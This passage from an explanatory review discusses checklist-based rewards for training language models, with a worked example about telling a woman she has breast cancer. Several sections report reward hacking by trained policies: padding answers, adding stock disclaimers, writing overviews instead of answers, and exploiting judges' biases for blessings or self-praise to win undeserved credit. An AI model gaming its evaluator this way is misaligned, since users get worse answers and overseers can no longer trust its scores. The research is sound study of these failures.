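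*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to items that separate the candidate responses. An item that every candidate passes is useless for choosing between them. However, an item that the judge grades erratically will also seem to separate the candidates, so this weighting could amplify noise for a quality like tact.

### From scores to training

RLCF trains the model with direct preference optimization rather than GRPO. The starting model writes two responses to each prompt, and RLCF keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item. In each pair, the response with the higher total score becomes the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one. Training then makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, without generating new responses.

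Discarding pairs whose two responses have similar scores removes many rankings that are probably grading noise. The exact rule seems unimportant. Selecting pairs by the difference in total scores worked almost as well, though performance fell sharply when either rule discarded 90% of the pairs. For tact, it matters more that the total score decides which response wins. A pair can enter the training set because one answer is far more tactful, yet the blunter answer can still win if it earns enough points on other items. Whether to make an item a condition for the reward instead is a separate design question.

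In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, probably because a description can satisfy a list of narrow questions, none of which checked whether there was an actual answer. For example, "This answer explains the term, offers reassurance and suggests questions for your doctor" could persuade a careless judge to pass three items, but the woman would learn nothing from it.

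RLCF still relies on one broad judgement to catch what the narrow items miss. Viswanathan and colleagues added a universal requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. A response must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and its tone must suit the context, whether professional, friendly, formal or neutral. This requirement breaks their own rules, since it covers at least two aspects of quality and needs a good deal of interpretation. The part about tone also comes close to tact.

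### Results against reward models and an unaided judge

The main experiment compared several ways of choosing between the same kinds of response pairs. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models. The unaided judge is the same model that grades RLCF's checklists, but it gives one overall score without a list, again averaged over 25 gradings. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of a GPT-4 model.

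| Source of the reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Unaided judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only RLCF improved the model on all five. The most informative comparison is with the unaided judge, which uses the same grading model and differs mainly in having no checklist. Training without the checklist lowered every score, though only slightly on Arena-Hard.

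Reward models did better on general conversation. Skywork was far ahead of RLCF on AlpacaEval, still led by 41.5 to 37.1 after correction for length, and was narrowly ahead on Arena-Hard. The three tests on which RLCF came first consist of instructions with explicit constraints, and a checklist extracted from an instruction contains just such constraints. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare the overall quality of answers to ordinary requests. Tact is closer to what these two benchmarks measure, since people rarely ask for it, so the paper's title is too sweeping for a quality like tact.

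The AlpacaEval result may not reflect a permanent weakness of checklists. Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on the same test, ahead of reward models that give one overall score. They used a newer model, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

A reward model can predict human preferences better than checklist scores and still be less useful for training. On the harder chat questions of RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer picks the better of two responses, the reward model Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and checklist scores 80.7%. The gap was much wider on safety, 93.0% to 71.4%, and Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF is not meant to replace safety training. The final version of the paper adds that RLCF also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. All the models trained were small, and in the main experiment a judge about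 ten times their size did the grading.

### Checklists built from expert answers

RLCF's checklists come from an instruction and some flawed attempts at it. In medicine, a checklist written this way may omit the most important fact because the model writing it may not have learned that fact. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore also give the model a reference answer, ideally from an expert, though a stronger language model may have written it. They built about 20,000 checklists each for medical and science questions, with an average of 7.5 items per checklist.

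One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 units but recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because rapid correction is risky. The two checklist items with the most weight check that the response uses the right formula and recommends about 150. Others check that it explains the partial dose, shows the calculation and uses the patient's measurements. Someone writing the checklist from the question alone would not think to include 150.

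The instructions for writing these checklists list empathy among the things an item may cover. The bicarbonate checklist has no item on empathy, which is reasonable for a dosage calculation. Half of the medical questions are about diagnosis, so success on them is only weak evidence about tact.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using 16 responses to each question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tried two ways of turning a checklist into a reward:

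- With explicit summing, the judge marks each item as met or not met, and the weighted-sum formula gives the reward. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Items about avoiding common pitfalls have a weight of 0.9.
- With an overall grade, the judge reads the response with the whole checklist in view and gives it one mark from 1 to 10.

The best version improved on a judge that gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a checklist by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, both in relative terms. The overall grade did better than explicit summing, which the researchers found brittle but easier to interpret, possibly because a judge giving an overall grade can discount an item that a response meets only technically, as when an otherwise cold letter opens with "I'm sorry". But the developer then can't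 see which item changed the reward, and the judge's general impressions have more influence.

How much of the gain comes from the checklist and how much from the reference answer? A smaller experiment, scored on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, helps to separate them:

| | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mark, no checklist | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall mark with a checklist | 32.0% | 35.9% |

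In the bottom row, the reference answer helped to write the checklist. A checklist or a reference answer alone adds about 8 points, and the two together add 12. A developer who already has good reference answers therefore gains less from a checklist. Checklists written by people gave 34.8%, about the same as the best automatic ones. For tact, reference answers would have to come from someone who is good at breaking bad news, and two such people might write very different ones.

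In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues instead obtain expert knowledge by deriving checklists from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge can consult the documents, but the policy never sees them. The trained model also improved on four mathematics and science tests unrelated to them.

Gunjal and colleagues' other comparisons suggest that the choice of items matters more than their weights. Training on only the essential items gave 34.9% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for full checklists. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. Removing the pitfall items made no difference, perhaps because language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a response will make. A fixed list of four general items (correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness) did worse than checklists written for each question. RLCF's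 universal requirement is just as general, but RLCF adds it to a specific list.

HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because its own scores come from checklists, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. A policy could do well on HealthBench by learning what that judge rewards, without giving better answers. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem, but multiple-choice questions can't measure tact.

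Checklists also helped when judges were used outside training. The researchers took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and made a worse version of each, for instance by removing a safety warning or making the tone more dismissive. With a checklist, judges of every size picked the approved answer more often, and the smallest judges improved most.

### A checklist for bad news

Suppose the woman's second biopsy report says "invasive ductal carcinoma". She asks the assistant whether that is cancer and mentions that she has to pick up her children in ten minutes. It is cancer, and the assistant has to tell her. Here are two possible replies, one longer than the other.

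> Yes, this is breast cancer, and I'm sorry, because that is hard to read. "Ductal carcinoma" is cancer that begins in the lining of a milk duct, and "invasive" means the cells have grown out of the duct. About nine in ten women with breast cancer are alive five years later. Your breast surgeon can go through the treatments with you.

> Yes, it is breast cancer. I'm sorry, that's hard news to get from a report. You don't have to decide anything before you pick up your children. When you have time, I can go through the report with you.

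This checklist follows the rules above as far as tact allows:

| Item | Weight | Longer reply | Shorter reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply say plainly that this is cancer? | 100 | yes | yes |
| Does it leave out survival figures, which she hasn't asked for? | 100 | no | yes |
| Does it acknowledge that the news is hard? | 60 | yes | yes |
| Does it explain "invasive" and "ductal carcinoma" in everyday words? | 60 | yes | no |
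| Does it avoid telling her how to feel? | 50 | yes | yes |
| Does it name someone who can answer her medical questions? | 30 | yes | no |

The weights add up to 400. Counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0, the longer reply scores 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75 and the shorter one 310 ÷ 400 = 0.775. The shorter reply wins only because the item on survival figures, which the longer reply fails, weighs 100, while the two items the shorter reply fails weigh 90 together. If the survival item weighed 80, the longer reply would win by 0.79 to 0.76, and with equal weights it would win by 0.83 to 0.67. Since GRPO rescales even small gaps, a modest change to one weight would reverse what the policy learns from these two replies.

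No item on the checklist captures the main reason to prefer the shorter reply, which is that it fits the ten minutes she has. The reply answers the one question she asked and leaves the rest until she can take it in, but the checklist penalises it for the points it postpones.

A developer could add the item "Does the reply take account of the ten minutes?", and candidate-based extraction might well produce it if one of the candidate replies had ignored them. But whoever writes that item has already done the tactful part by noticing that the ten minutes mattered, and the next patient's message will contain some other detail. A more general item, such as "Does the reply suit what she can take in right now?", would cover both patients, but the judge would have to infer something that isn't on the page. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study disagreed over a similar question, about demonstrated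 understanding.

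## What do checklists miss, and how do trained models exploit that?

On the bad-news checklist, the shorter reply lost marks for leaving out explanations that could wait. Medical examiners have long argued over a similar problem with human trainees. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), trainees move through short stations, each with a task such as interviewing an actor playing a patient, and an examiner scores each task. The examiner may tick off a checklist of actions, give a global rating (one overall judgement on a scale), or do both. Trainees may rehearse for the test, but unlike a policy in training, they aren't adjusted thousands of times to raise their marks. OSCEs therefore give some idea of what a checklist misses before a policy starts to exploit it.

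### Checklists and expert ratings in clinical examinations

Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgery residents at eight stations, where the residents operated on models. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist for the task and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

Global ratings were more consistent from station to station than checklist scores. On a measure where 1 is the maximum, they reached 0.89 when surgeons filled in a checklist first and 0.85 when they didn't, compared with 0.79 for the checklists. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%, so the surgeons had evidently noticed signs of experience that were not on the list. Filling in the checklist first did not make their global ratings any more reliable or valid.

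In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) concluded that checklist scores in clinical exams do not rise with expertise. One plausible explanation is that experienced doctors need fewer questions to reach a diagnosis and so earn fewer ticks. But Wood and Pugh (2019) point out that the claim rests mainly on two psychiatry stations. They compared checklists with rating scales at 27 internal medicine stations, using residents in their first to fourth years. Both kinds of score rose equally with training at 13 stations. The ratings rose while the checklist scores did not at only one station.

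Other studies are divided too:

- In the study by Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, examiners used checklists for 39 medical students and a single global rating per station for another 57. The two methods were equally reliable and had similar correlations with a multiple-choice test.
- In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with global ratings. The global ratings had a modest correlation with a knowledge test (0.27), and the checklist scores had no significant one.
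- In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart scans by 45 physicians, both methods distinguished levels of expertise and the checklist was the more reliable. Its items had a five-point scale, though, instead of the usual yes or no.

A later systematic review covers 45 studies that used both methods in simulated tasks. Checklist scores and global ratings had an average correlation of 0.76. Two examiners agreed about equally well with either method (0.81 for checklists, 0.78 for global ratings), but global ratings were more consistent across stations (0.80 versus 0.69). The reviewers found checklists better than earlier work had suggested. They also noted that every task needs its own checklist and that global ratings may better capture the subtler parts of expertise.

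Checklists work reasonably well for clinical skills, especially when the task has definite steps. Most of the review's studies were about surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation or anaesthesia, so we can learn little from them about tact. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, by Homer, Fuller and colleagues, reports that OSCE checklists have moved from plain yes/no items towards key features and grouped actions, which can have different weights.

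### When a checklist helps a language-model judge

The global ratings in these studies came from experienced clinicians. A language model may have less judgement than they do, so a checklist could help it more. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, guessed that a judge needs a checklist only when its verdict is uncertain. They ran each judge ten times without a checklist and used one only where the ten verdicts varied by more than a set amount. They tested 48 combinations of eight judges and six ways of writing checklists.

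In the first test, the judge picked the better of two responses. Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations, and six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. In the second test, the judge scored single responses from 1 to 5, and selective use made no significant difference in any combination.

The human ratings may explain part of this contrast. People agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, but the correlation between their scores for single responses was only 0.35 on easier tasks and 0.52 on harder ones. When people disagree this much, there is little shared opinion for a checklist to help a judge match. The two tests differ in other ways, so this is only a guess. If it is right, checklists will help least with qualities people disagree about, such as tact.

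To find items that did harm, Furuhashi's team also took checklists that had moved a small judge's marks away from people's marks and removed the items one at a time. For about 40% of the items, removal brought the judge closer to the human marks, though usually not by much. Yet when the researchers read 102 harmful items, they considered over 85% of them usable, and 77% of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks.

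Furuhashi and colleagues think that inconsistent human ratings may be the cause. Another possibility is that people accept an item as valid but give it less weight than the judge does. For example, the shorter reply about breast cancer doesn't name anyone who can answer medical questions, and a reader might agree that this is a fault but hardly care. A list of individually reasonable items can therefore produce a worse overall mark.

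### What a policy learns from a lenient judge

During training, the policy also changes in response to the marks. The medical experiment in which a weak judge gave more and more undeserved credit was one of four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and on science questions, with each of two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They compared the judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel even less often in science (75.8% of items) than in medicine. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% of items in both subjects, but it is much more expensive to run.

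The researchers compared judge and panel every 25 training steps. At each comparison they looked only at new credits, meaning items that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as not met 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits.

Suppose the health assistant has just gained credit on items with weights of 100, 60 and 40, and the whole panel rejects the last two. The exploitation rate is (60 + 40) ÷ 200 = 50%. This is a conservative estimate, because a credit counts as legitimate if even one panel member approves it. The rate includes only newly gained credit, so it measures what the model is learning at that point in training.

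| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, the policies were mostly learning how to get credit they didn't deserve. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better. Their rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

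The effect on HealthBench, which neither the judges nor the panel graded, was smaller. The model scored 21.4% before training. With the weak judge, it reached 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at the end. By HealthBench's own checklists, even the weak judge improved the model overall, but part of the gain was lost, and the training score did not show the loss.

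The panel is also an imperfect reference. The researchers compared every judge with medical experts' marks on about 3,200 items using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. The weak judge was therefore only about four points worse than the panel on answers that no policy had adapted to it. A similar test before training would have given little warning of what followed.

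### How undeserved credit arises

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. A language model compared the judges' explanations and described what had gone wrong in each case. Three types of mistake were about equally common, and each could easily occur on the bad-news checklist:

- *Partial credit for a compound item* (36%). The item requires several things and the judge accepts some of them. "Does it explain 'invasive' and 'ductal carcinoma' in everyday words?" passes although the reply explains only "invasive".
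- *Treating something implied as if the reply had stated it* (35%). "Does the reply say plainly that this is cancer?" passes because the reply mentions an oncologist.
- *Loose matching* (29%). "Does it acknowledge that the news is hard?" passes because the reply calls breast cancer a serious disease.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Stronger judges are evidently more careful overall, but they still make all three types of mistake.

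A developer can prevent many mistakes of the first type by splitting compound items, without changing the judge. The second type is harder to handle when the quality is tact. For example, "You don't have to decide anything before you pick up your children" acknowledges that the news is overwhelming without saying so. A judge that gave no credit for anything implied would give none here, and the policy would learn to state its sympathy explicitly.

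Judges may also favour features that are not on the checklist. These biases are hard to study because a real judge has many at once, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted them one at a time. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found the planted feature. The four features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on health questions and on an instruction-following task.

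In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to start earlier when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. The two exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following task and the special format in health answers. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced these features by chance, so it had little opportunity to learn that they were rewarded.

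The damage depended on which feature the bonus rewarded. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without a bonus. After training with a bonus for blessings, it scored 43.2%, losing nearly all of that gain. With a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1%, lower than before training.

A judge of tact that overvalues sympathetic phrases is probably at the dangerous end of this range. Tactful answers tend to contain more of these phrases than tactless ones, so ordinary training would make the phrases more common, and the policy would soon learn to use them for the extra reward.

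### Knowing when to stop without a stronger judge

In the runs with a weak judge, the training score was still rising at the end, long after the score from a panel of three leading models had peaked. Consulting the panel repeatedly is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a check that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap.

At each checkpoint they show the policy the checklist and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable each answer is for the same policy when it sees only the question:

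gap = average of (log-probability without the checklist − log-probability with it),

where both log-probabilities are averages per word fragment. If the average is −0.9 without the checklist and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative, because an answer written to fit a checklist is more probable when the checklist is in view. A gap closer to zero means that the policy's ordinary answers have become more like those it writes when it knows the criteria.

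In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. In the medicine run with the weak judge, a developer who stopped training when the gap stopped closing would have stopped at almost the right moment.

The gap is useful partly because answers written from the checklist are good by the panel's standards. Even before training, the medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the checklist. During training with the weak judge, its answers without the checklist never scored above 0.38. The model could already satisfy most of the criteria when given them, and had to learn to do so without seeing the checklist.

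Both kinds of answer can have a fault that the checklist doesn't mention, and the gap won't show it. Judges who didn't see the checklist didn't find steady improvement, even though the gap under the strong judge kept closing until the end of training in both subjects.

### A strong judge with an incomplete list

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The three panel members judged each pair of answers twice, once with the checklist and once without. With the checklist, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%.

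Without the checklist, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

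The judges without a checklist were still told to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions may have favoured the untrained model, and others might have produced a less lopsided result than 78.4%. The fall in factual correctness, which all three judges reported, is harder to attribute to a preference for short answers. In the same comparison on HealthBench questions, the conflict was milder. Factual correctness fell by 0.42 points instead of 0.85, and the overall rating by 0.24 instead of 1.02, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

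The weighting of checklist items helps explain how the same three models can reach opposite verdicts. The researchers classified 12,956 items by what the judge had to check. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the total weight. Items that penalise faults, such as a false statement or an invented detail, had 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. This imbalance is understandable because someone writing a checklist can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer can be misleading or tedious.

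When a checklist gives most of its weight to content, adding material nearly always raises the score. Suppose it gives 90 points for content and 10 for avoiding faults. An extra paragraph that gains 15 points for content and loses all 10 for faults still raises the score by 5, because gains on one item can offset losses on another.

The policy changed much as this arithmetic predicts. During training, the share of presence items its answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault items they satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimer items, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can satisfy many of those with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

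The researchers also followed individual questions through training. When an answer satisfied more presence items, it tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed, so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly by saying more.

These are correlations, and Mahmoud's team did not retrain the model on a better-balanced list to confirm the explanation. Adding prohibitions might not be enough, since the pitfall items in Gunjal and colleagues' checklists made no difference. The prohibitions probably have to cover faults that actually appear in the policy's outputs.

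This matters a lot for tact, because tact often means leaving things out. On the bad-news checklist, the items against giving survival figures and against telling the woman how to feel have 150 of the 400 points, a much larger share than such items have in the medical lists above. But no item penalises length, so a policy could add three more paragraphs of explanation without losing a point.

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in the overall rating from about 2.3 points to 1 in medicine, and from about 1.7 to 0.3 in science. But in both subjects, the judges without a checklist still preferred the original model.

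### Dropping items at random

A fixed checklist rewards the same items at every step, so a trick that satisfies one of them earns reward every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by randomly leaving out some items.

To measure the problem, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of difficult HealthBench questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with reward models.

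A constant difference in strictness can't account for this, because it would move one curve up or down without bending it. By late in training, the answers had also become mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

With dropout, each training step removes a new random share of the checklist items, usually 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. At least three items always remain. All responses to the same prompt must be scored on the same items because GRPO compares their rewards.

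When half of the six items are dropped at each step, which of the two replies about breast cancer scores higher depends on which items remain. One step might keep the items on stating the diagnosis plainly (100), using everyday words (60) and naming someone who can answer questions (30). The longer reply then scores 190 ÷ 190 = 1 and the shorter one scores 100 ÷ 190 = 0.53. Another step might keep the items on survival figures (100), acknowledging the hard news (60) and not telling her how to feel (50). The longer reply then scores 110 ÷ 210 = 0.52 and the shorter one scores 1.

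Yang, Guo and colleagues offer some mathematics to explain why this might discourage tricks. Let f be the chance of dropping an item, w its weight, and δ the difference between a response's result on that item and the group's average result. The response's lead over the group is the sum of w × δ over all items. With dropout,

expected lead = (1 − f) × lead on the full list,

variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of (w × δ)².

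Suppose one response leads by 6 points on a single item, and another leads by 1 point on each of six items. With f = 0.5, both have an expected lead of 3, but the variance is 9 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The policy gets a noisier signal about the response that depends on one item, and noise slows learning. The researchers treat this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism. The calculation also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes with the items.

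The table gives the stronger judge's average score (%) between steps 400 and 600:

| Subject and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

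The gains are up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The medical figure is shaky because it comes from one of two runs of the 4-billion-parameter policy with 50% dropout, and the other run averaged 23.1%, no better than training without dropout. Nearly every other result comes from a single run, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The improvement in science is more convincing because it is larger and appears at all three policy sizes.

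Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the largest policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peaks were about the same. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, about ten points above the later average with dropout. Stopping in time therefore works better than dropout, which mainly protects developers who can't tell when to stop. Dropout's advantage persisted when the researchers extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes through the training questions.

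Dropping too many checklist items can lower the score. At a 60% dropout rate, the medical score was 27.7%, slightly below the result without dropout, perhaps because the remaining items covered too little of what makes an answer good.

Dropout often fails to remove a requirement that several checklist items repeat. If three items cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise the policy still earns some reward for the same behaviour. A variant called block dropout groups similar items and removes them together, so the whole requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six reported comparisons. However, one of those comparisons used the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs, and ordinary dropout would have won with the stronger run.

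Giving more weight to the items on which responses differ had the opposite effect to dropout. The researchers tested one such method, POW3R, and its medical score was 27.0%, lower than with no intervention. The items on which responses differ may be exactly the ones the policy is learning to exploit. This is a reason for caution about the similar weighting that Cook and colleagues introduced for choosing between responses.

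The detailed medical results are discouraging for tact. At the end of the 8-billion-parameter run with 50% dropout, the stronger judge passed 44.0% of the items on awareness of the patient's context, compared with 31.3% without dropout. On communication items, the rates were almost the same, at 35.9% with dropout and 35.4% without.

### Repairing the list before training

A stricter judge can refuse credit for an item that a reply doesn't satisfy, and dropout can make a trick less reliable, but neither can deduct marks for a fault that isn't on the list. If a reply blames a woman for her cancer but satisfies every item, and no item mentions blame, even a perfect judge will give it full marks.

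Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, look for such omissions before training begins, by having language models attack the checklist:

1. An attacker writes a response that should pass every item but has a serious defect.
2. The usual judge checks that the response really gets full marks, and a separate judge checks that the defect is real and makes the response substantially worse.
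3. Another model revises the checklist to catch the defect.
4. The revision stands only if the response now fails at least one item and a reviewer finds that the valid items are still intact.

The checklist repair continues for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change. In one of the paper's examples, a checklist for a question about the capital of France asks only whether the response names Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the repaired checklist adds a check on its location.

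The researchers tested the lists on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. With checklists that a model had written directly from the question, the judge chose the better response 70.1% of the time. With repaired checklists, it did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to between 71% and 73% when the researchers skipped either writing out actual responses or trying to defeat the list. Policies trained on the repaired lists also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

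The improvement was largest on questions where mistakes are clear-cut. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 83.3% on one set of mathematics questions and from 53.7% to 67.1% on a set of reasoning questions. It rose by only about 4 points on the two sets of ordinary chat questions.

This difference is understandable, because the method relies on the separate judge in step 2 to recognise defects without the list. An attacker could easily write a reply that satisfies all six items on the bad-news checklist but also says the woman should have seen a doctor sooner. Most judges would see the problem, and the repaired list would include an item about blame. But if the attacker writes a kind, accurate, six-paragraph reply to someone who has only ten minutes, and the judge sees nothing wrong with it, the attack counts as a failure and the list doesn't change.

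## Should a checklist item add to the reward or be a condition for it?

Adding a missing item to a checklist helps only if failing that item can change which reply wins. Suppose the checklist for the woman whose report says "invasive ductal carcinoma" has ten items of equal weight, and the decisive one is that the reply must tell her this is cancer. One reply tells her and meets four of the other items, so it scores 0.5. Another is warm, well organised and full of explanations, but never tells her. It meets eight of the other nine items, so it scores 0.8. This is compensation, where points on some criteria make up for failing another. Given these two replies, GRPO would make replies like the second more likely.

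The alternative is to make the item a gate, a condition that cancels some or all of a reply's reward if the reply doesn't meet it. If telling her is a gate on the whole reward, the first reply still gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. A gate applies to each reply separately, while a neutral constraint applies to the policy's average.

### A policy that scores higher and answers worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how much damage compensation can do. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with GRPO on medical questions from RubricHub. Each question had a checklist of about 30 items, and the reward was the usual weighted sum. They then graded the model's HealthBench answers in two ways:

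- Coverage is the score on criteria written for the individual conversation, which are the same kind of list the policy trained on.
- Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that played no part in training. These ask whether the response gets the decision right for this particular user.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the same answers on both measures, so its general strictness can't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions.

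One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, neither of which gives credit for breadth. The first requires advice to seek emergency care to be urgent enough without being alarmist, and not so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from getting help. The second requires the reply to ask for the details that decide whether this is an emergency, or to say what to do in each likely situation.

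Judges that saw no checklist also preferred the untrained model in medicine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts. No doctor graded these answers, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts on the same kind of criteria almost as closely as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

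Mahmoud and colleagues had found a similar reversal and attributed it to checklists that leave out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the reversal to letting checklist items add to the reward.

### Groups of items that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups before training. The groups follow the phases of a medical consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding what happens next. A language model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one yes/no verdict on whether the response meets it. The response earns the combined weight of a group's items if it satisfies all of them, and nothing otherwise.

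Each description also ends with a failure clause, which names something that fails the group whatever else the response contains, such as delaying urgent care. Without this clause, a needless test or a buried warning may not lower the reward.

One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 checklist items are sorted into four groups: recognising an emergency (59 of 233 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Tact would presumably belong in the last group. A reply could score nothing in that group and still earn 91% of the reward.

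Grouping changes what a single item is worth. Under a weighted sum, making the policy slightly more likely to meet an item always raises the expected reward at the same rate, which is the item's share of the total weight. With groups, and assuming that the policy meets items independently of one another, the rate is

(group's share of the total weight) × (probability of meeting every other item in the group).

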